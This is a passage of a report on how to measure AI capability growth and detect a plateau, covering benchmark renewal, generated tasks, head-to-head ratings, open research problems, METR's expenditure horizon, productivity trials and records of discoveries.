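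Removing the easiest questions leaves room for scores to rise but makes editions of a benchmark hard to compare. If models improve by three points while the new questions are three points harder, the top score stays flat, just as it would if models had stopped improving. If capability stopped growing and the team kept removing easy questions, scores would fall even though no model had got worse.

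Running the same older models on both editions separates the two effects, because any change in their scores must come from the questions. With one model and two completely different sets of 1,000 questions, the estimated change has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Using 16 models could reduce this to 0.6 points if their mistakes were independent. But LiveBench keeps only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on its leaderboard, so the older models needed for this comparison gradually drop off.

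A team can also keep a fixed set of tasks alongside the changing one. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes software that collects recent bug reports and fixes, sets up each project and runs its tests without human help. *DARE* (2026) uses a fixed set of 300 tasks from the same benchmark for repeatable results. The fixed set is better for following a trend, while the fresh one is better for catching contamination. Full automation can let unfair tasks through, because running the tests confirms only that the human fix passes, which was also true of the unfair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

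### Tasks written by a program

A program can produce new items on demand and check the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, with adjustable complexity, in subjects from algebra to games. Generating an item takes almost no effort, so a tester can use 10,000 and measure a score near 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point. If capability growth stopped, new models would score no higher than old ones at any complexity setting, and testers would notice within a release or two.

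Having so many items also makes it possible to distinguish between models with success rates near 100%. In a review of capability measures, METR (2026) suggests counting the "nines" of reliability with the formula −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. A model that succeeds 99% of the time scores 2, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 3, and the score has no maximum. The second model would fail about ten items on a test of 10,000, but probably none on a test of 100.

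This works only if the answer keys contain fewer errors than the models' answers. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited the 50 generators in *Reasoning Core* and found subtle mismatches between the problems, their wording, the expected answers and the scoring, any one of which can affect thousands of items.

Difficulty settings also need testing. *ArgGYM* (2026), which generates problems about arguments, has 15 levels that represent "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". *Agentick* (2026) tested four AI agents on its four levels and found average success rates of 55%, 33%, 22% and 17%. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, the drop between the first two levels is more than three times as large as the drop between the last two. One agent's rate fell only from 11.0% to 9.8% between the two hardest levels, which is less than the standard error of the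 difference with 925 runs at each level.

*Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) has an AI adjust a generator's settings until a target model succeeds at a chosen rate. A team that repeated this for each new model would always see about the same score, so it would have to track progress by how the settings change.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from programming problems that models have already mastered. It first changes the reference solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a new problem and tests to match. Leading models averaged over 90% on LiveCodeBench but scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on a 91-problem set that combines altered problems with hard originals. However, BenchEvolver keeps an altered problem only if a chosen group of models does worse on it than on the original, so it would continue to produce low scores even if capability stopped growing.

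Developers can also train models on a generator's problems, and *REASONING GYM* and *Reasoning Core* were designed for this. A testing team should keep some generators private, and use other methods for abilities that a program can't check, such as research judgment.

### Head-to-head ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings, using the formula

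chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. This is the curve from item response theory, with a second model in place of the item. As *RSI Arena* (2026) explains, a gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes. No rating is the highest possible, because a better model can always beat the current leader.

The ratings only have meaning relative to each other. *RSI Arena* sets the average rating to 1,000. If five models average 1,000 and a sixth joins at 1,300, the average rises to 1,050. Resetting it to 1,000 takes 50 points from every model, even though the original five have not changed.

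According to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), every development version of the chess engine Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same old version to measure progress. That opponent eventually becomes too weak, though. Once the newer engine is 800 rating points ahead, it wins 99% of the time and its score is close to the ceiling, so testers need a chain of increasingly strong opponents.

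*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows why comparisons between models are more useful than verdicts on whether their answers are good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that an average model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, a gain of about 220 rating points. The share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, so anyone using it to measure quality would have seen a plateau.

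The voters had become harsher. On pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even among votes by the same person. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by estimating it from votes on other unchanged models, so any team that asks people for absolute scores should mix in some old answers.

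Ratings could quickly show that growth has stopped. If ratings rise 220 points in 15 months, a new model should win about 56% of votes against one released three months earlier. With no growth, it would win 50%, and 1,000 votes are enough to distinguish the two rates. But votes could also approach 50% because visitors can't judge which of two expert answers is right, or because their prompts are too easy. Visitors also prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and *RSI Arena* corrects for this preference.

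Companies can distort ratings too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could choose which results to publish. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was. The site had also removed 205 of 243 public models without notice, which makes old and new models harder to compare. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their proposals to ban score retraction and limit private testing are sensible.

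*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their ratings implied. Ratings therefore understate the difference between a new version and its predecessor, so sites should also publish the results of direct votes between the two.

### Unsolved research problems

Models can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Solving one also shows directly that AI can advance a field. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that announcements of AI solving open problems omit how many others the AI tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Giving every model the same list of problems and the same budget fixes this.

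Grading is harder without a known answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) describes a set of unsolved problems, with four attempts per problem for each model. A program checks each proposed solution, and a mathematician then confirms it. This method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as constructing an object with unusual properties. If no such object exists, no model can pass. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers could miss correct solutions.

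Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a formal, computer-verifiable proof or disproof of each conjecture. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) also gives credit for partial progress on its 82 problems, which yields more information per problem but depends on the evaluators' judgment.

All these sets produce few data points. At $300 per problem, running one model on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures costs up to $20,400. GPT-6 Astra's two successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%. Successes also come at irregular intervals. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems* reports that the first problem AI solved in Epoch AI's set was a 2019 conjecture that its two authors had tried and failed several times to prove. A year without another success could mean that AI capabilities had stopped growing or that the remaining problems were much harder.

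A solved problem also becomes less reliable as a test, because later models may train on the solution. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has removed some solved problems from its set. If Adamczewski and Bloom removed the two problems that GPT-6 Astra settled, an equally capable successor would probably score close to zero on the other 66, and AI would seem to have got worse. Testers can avoid this by running all current models on each new batch before anyone publishes a solution, and comparing models only within a batch.

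### Scoring by result and cost

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no final answer, only better and worse results. *FrontierCS* (2025) has 156 computer science problems of this kind and scores the quality of each solution. But an agent with a bigger budget can often find a better solution, so the score alone is incomplete.

METR (July 2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI agent improves a result at least as much as people with the same budget would. The measure relies on current agents' tendency to beat people on small budgets, because they find the easy improvements quickly, and to fall behind on large ones.

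METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two contestants and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

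Six models then worked from the record of March 2026, each spending up to $10,000 over five days on AI use and computing. METR reran their solutions to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of these two models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

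The table shows how much the horizons depend on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the estimated human cost of each 1% speed-up changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the lowest estimate reverses the order of the two models. Once an agent stops improving, its horizon is the total speed-up multiplied by that cost. METR should therefore always publish the curves of speed-up against spending, which don't depend on the human estimate.

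If capability stopped growing, new and old models that started from the same record would get the same horizon. But a newer model's training data may include the methods people used to beat that record, and METR found contamination in runs that started from an older record. Starting from the newest record avoids this, but other agents may already have found the easy improvements, which would shorten the horizon. A fair comparison would require rerunning an older model from each new starting point, at up to $10,000 a run.

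The dollar horizon has no upper limit, but it stops working once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. METR's review recommends instead dividing the human cost of reaching a given result by the AI's cost. If people need $10,000 and an agent needs $100, the ratio is 100, and it can keep rising as agents get cheaper.

### Trials of productivity

A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps people with their real work. In its first trial, in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task that experienced programmers planned to do. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design (METR, 2026).

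Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. With AI, returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks and new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

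This selection could create a false plateau. Suppose a programmer's tasks are equally long, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 80% on the other half. The overall saving is 45%, but a programmer who submits only the first half to the trial will show a saving of 10%. As AI improves, it saves a lot of time on more tasks, and programmers leave those out of the trial too, so the measured saving may hardly change.

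METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign everyone the same tasks, which stops people from choosing their own but makes the work less realistic. Randomly giving each person AI for all tasks or for none would also reduce the problem of people choosing their tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Surveys are cheaper. In one that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median gain from AI of 1.4 to 2 times, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

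A trial also doesn't measure capability alone. If models stopped improving, people could still become faster for years by learning to use them well.

### Records of discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, public records should eventually show it. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in pace in three areas, using AI agents to collect the data.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, and outside evidence confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was on course for 2.5 times its 2025 total, although only 1.3% of its reports credited AI. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, partly because such records lag, but perhaps also because the new discoveries are less serious on average.

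Mathematics had probably sped up as well. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online each month doubled between January and July 2026. A better measure is how many problems people solve from lists written before AI could help. METR found three solved with AI in 2026 across five such lists, which it calls weak evidence of a speed-up. The speed-up seems clearer for the much longer list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but METR could date those solutions only roughly.

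METR found no clear speed-up in seven records of optimization, including the NanoGPT contest and the speed of commercial planning software. This is surprising, since AI companies report using their models for this kind of work. The companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, or people may have spent more money on finding vulnerabilities.

Records of discoveries made with AI models have no ceiling and show effects on the world that a benchmark can't, but they are poor at detecting a plateau in capability. If capability stopped improving, the number of discoveries could still rise as more people used the same models, or fall as the easier discoveries ran out. Comparing discoveries with spending would help, but companies rarely publish what they spend.

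### Rules to set in advance

Before seeing the scores, a team should decide how it will renew a test, so that nobody can drop the test because of an unwelcome result. The figures below are original calculations based on the assumptions in earlier sections.

**When to add harder items** depends on how long they take to build. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy. If a team needs six months and its benchmark has a slope of 5, the best score will climb from about 70% to 90% while the team works, at the expected growth of 0.55 units a year. The team should therefore start when the best model reaches 70% of the audited ceiling, or about 37% if growth is twice as fast. A reasonable compromise is to write a small batch at 37% and the rest at 70%. Tying the work to scores instead of dates also saves money if the best score stalls at, say, 50%, because the team never pays for the second batch.

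New items should fill the large gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the gaps between the difficulties of neighbouring items in 25 benchmarks. They prove that no number of reruns can reliably detect an improvement that falls entirely within a gap. This is a worst case, because most real improvements probably affect nearby difficulties too. Adding three items to a benchmark shrank the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Filling gaps doesn't add headroom, so a benchmark also needs items harder than any it already has.

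A team can retire a test for frontier models when two successive top-scoring models score within two standard errors of the audited ceiling and repeated runs show no further gain in reliability. If scores level off well below the ceiling, the team should check for faulty items, a restrictive setup and contamination before retiring the test.

Anchors should be items that experts have checked and that some old and new models pass only part of the time. Thirty anchors near a model's level, each with a discrimination of 4, measure its ability with an error of 0.09 units, or about two months of progress. The team should spread anchors over the whole range of difficulty and keep running the fixed panel of old models on each new edition. Some anchors should be private, because anchors stay in use longest and so are also the most likely to leak.

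**What to hold in reserve.** Private items don't seem to make a test last longer, but they reveal whether public scores are inflated. With 50 private items, a team can detect inflation of about 20 points, and with 200 it can detect 10 points. A company may see any item that testers send to its servers, so the team should divide the reserve into batches and treat each batch as exposed after using it. The team can test models with downloadable weights on its own computers without exposing any items.

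Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of trusting evaluators who hide parts of their process. Independent experts should audit each batch of questions before use, and the team should publish the batch once newer ones have replaced it.
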